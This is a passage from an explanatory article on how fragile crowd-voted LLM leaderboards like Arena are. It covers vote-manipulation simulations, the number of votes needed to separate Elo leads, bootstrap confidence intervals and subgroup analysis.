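GPT-5.1, which the researchers used as a judge, classified the two Arena votes as atypical, but they weren't necessarily mistakes. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters may have misclicked or not paid attention, but says nobody can know what was on their minds. A voter might also have an unusual criterion. Someone who votes for a weak model because the strong one refused to answer has not made a mistake. Deleting atypical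 votes would therefore remove minority opinions as well as errors.

Manipulation is a separate problem, in which a voter misreports a preference or tries to make a real one count for more than it should. Fleisig and colleagues simulated several strategies on a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes. They found that voting dishonestly, choosing prompts selectively and adding other models could each raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and together by up to 45. Most gains were smaller. Some simulations added votes equal to about a tenth of the dataset, which would be hard to do unnoticed on a live site. The researchers also propose defenses against each strategy.

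These strategies exploit the same properties that produced the odd result with models A, B and C, so honest behavior can have similar effects. For example, a model will rise in the ranking if many new users arrive who write in a language it handles especially well.

### Which differences in rank survive

Large leads are easier to distinguish from a tie than small ones. The table shows roughly how many direct votes between two models this takes at 95% confidence, if every voter picks a side.

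| Lead in Elo points | Expected win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 460,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 |

Leaderboards also learn from comparisons with other models, so they can manage with fewer direct votes.

Many leaderboards publish confidence intervals to show which leads could be due to chance. Arena has computed its intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random set of votes from the real ones, allowing repeats, and refits the ranking each time. The spread of a model's scores across these rounds gives its interval. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The places in SEAL Showdown's table fit this rule. A GPT-5.2 model and Gemini 3 Flash share first place, and the next model is second instead of third, presumably because only one of the two has an interval entirely above its own.

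Ranks based on intervals are harder to change. Huang and colleagues changed the leader by removing two Arena votes, but had to remove 29 to change which models shared first place. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) used a stricter test, which required the lower model to move ahead with no overlap between the intervals. This took about 13 times as many altered votes as a simple change of order, but changing at most 5% of the votes was still enough on several datasets. The exact number depends partly on the method. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi had to remove five votes to change the leader on the same Arena data, compared with two for Huang and colleagues.

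A bootstrap interval estimates how much the scores would vary if the same kind of people sent the same kind of prompts and voted again. It assumes that the votes are independent, although one visitor may cast hundreds. It doesn't cover a change in who votes, what they ask, which criterion they use or which other models take part, and it can't detect an organized campaign. With a million votes on each pair in the three-model example, the intervals would be tiny and B would clearly rank first, even though A would still beat B 55 to 45.

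Splitting the votes by group is a better way to check for differences in criteria. If model X has a higher average win rate than model Y in every group, against the same rivals, it also has a higher one when the groups are combined, however many people from each group voted. Few leads hold in every group, though. In HUMAINE, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and on all four individual qualities, but young Americans preferred Magistral Medium.
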